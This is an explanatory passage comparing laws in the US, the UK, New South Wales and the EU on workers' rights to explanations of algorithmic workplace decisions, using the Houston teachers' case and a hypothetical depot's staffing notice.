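US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of a decision made by software. Public employees can sometimes rely on the Constitution. In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), teachers challenged scores that a private company, SAS, calculated from their pupils' test results. The district used the scores in decisions about the teachers' jobs. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so the teachers could not recalculate their scores.

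The district accepted that the scores could contain mistakes but did not promptly correct them, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could alter other teachers' scores. A federal court in Texas found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and it allowed their claim that the procedure was unfair to go to trial. It rejected their other claims, including the argument that using the scores was irrational.

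The court did not order SAS to reveal its method. It considered that, if secret scores made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to stop using them for such decisions. The European court instead has a judge or regulator examine the secret information and decide what to release. The Texas approach would protect staff without anyone having to understand the formula, but staff would never learn whether the old scores were wrong.

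The case settled later in 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. There was no trial, and the ruling does not bind other courts, but it is a useful argument for other public employees. It rests on the same constitutional protection as K.W. v. Armstrong, the Idaho case. That protection applies only to public bodies, and a teacher must also have a legally protected interest in keeping the job. It does not cover a private depot, and it probably would not cover a staffing level for a whole school.

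Several states have laws on warehouse quotas. The first, California's, took effect in 2022 and covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. A quota is an amount of work that an employee must complete in a set time or risk discipline. Employers must describe in writing each quota and the possible penalty for missing it. A worker who believes a quota kept her from taking a break or made her violate a safety rule can ask for her own speed records for the last 90 days.

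New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. New York also lets workers ask for combined speed data on similar employees at the same site. That data could help a packer show that nobody reaches 100 parcels without skipping a break, which is the kind of problem a stale labour standard tends to cause.

At the depot, 100 parcels per worker is a quota if packers get warnings for missing it, but not if the depot uses the figure only to plan rosters. The figure of 22 workers per shift is not a quota either, since no packer can face discipline for the size of the roster. California's law does not require an employer to say when it last timed the work or how it arrived at 100. But it forbids quotas that prevent people from taking their breaks, and workers can challenge the number on that ground without knowing how the employer set it.

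Newer state rules cover automated decisions more generally. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to notify staff when they use AI in decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline and other conditions of employment. Its main purpose is to prevent discrimination, and the notice need not explain any particular result.

California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, go further. They cover software that replaces or largely replaces human judgement in important decisions, including the assignment of work and pay. They let a person ask about the logic and outcome of such a decision, but again only if the decision is about them. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so workers can't yet use this right as of December 2026.

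### Britain and New South Wales

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its rules on automated decisions from February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to let software take significant decisions alone, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must still give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

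Under the new rules, a decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, which should make it harder for an employer to avoid the rules by pointing to a manager who never looks at the result. But the decision must still significantly affect an individual, so the new rules cover a shift of 22 no better than the old ones did. British courts may take account of the judgment on CK's credit check but don't have to follow it.

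New South Wales treats this as a matter of workplace safety. In early 2026, its parliament passed amendments on "digital work systems" that require businesses to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that work allocated by software does not put workers' health and safety at risk. Businesses must consider whether a system creates excessive workloads or unreasonable performance measures. Union officials who hold an entry permit can also inspect a system when they suspect a breach.

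This covers a whole team more directly than a right to an individual explanation does. If 22 packers were doing the work of 24, they could complain about the workload without anyone having to prove that the program made a decision about one of them. An inspection could also reveal the date of the labour standard. An employer in the state should check which provisions have started, especially the power of inspection, before relying on this account.

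### The depot's notice under the strictest rule

The Platform Work Directive has the strictest requirements of these laws for explanations to workers. Italy is one of the four states that met the deadline. Suppose the depot is there, the Italian law follows the directive closely, and a court has found the depot to be a platform. The better of the two notices, which gives the data's dates and the recent shortages, would then meet only some of the requirements.

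| What the directive requires | What the notice contains | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of decision that software makes or supports | The staffing number for one shift | Not if the program also assigns shifts or triggers warnings |
| The kinds of data, the main parameters and how much each counts | The parcel forecast, 100 parcels per worker, the safety margin, and the effects of Thursday and the sale | Probably |
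| How a worker's own data or behaviour influences decisions | Nothing | Not if the packers' output helps to set the labour standard |
| A contact person with training and authority | The shift supervisor and the planning analyst | Yes, if the depot gives them both |
| A written reply within two weeks when a worker asks for a review | A promise to correct the forecast by 22 October | No, because it does not tell staff how to request a review |

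The depot could fill most of these gaps by giving packers a permanent information sheet on their first working day and updating it before each change. The daily notice could then stay short. The sheet should tell packers whether their parcel counts are used to set the standard, because people who hurry to clear a backlog may be raising next month's target without knowing it.

The notice also includes details that the directive does not expressly require: the dates of the records, the last timing of the work, the 10 short shifts out of 20 and the list of what the program leaves out. The depot could delete all of these and still comply. Even the poor notice, with its two main factors and undated accuracy figure, might pass if the depot added a contact person and a sheet on data and parameters, even though the target fails on half of all shifts.

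The directive allows collective agreements that are more favourable to workers, so a union could negotiate for every notice to include the missing dates and recent errors. When a platform plans to introduce or substantially change such a system, workers' representatives can choose an expert to examine it if they need one. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's fees if they are proportionate. The expert could start by asking for the log of short shifts and the date when somebody last timed the work.
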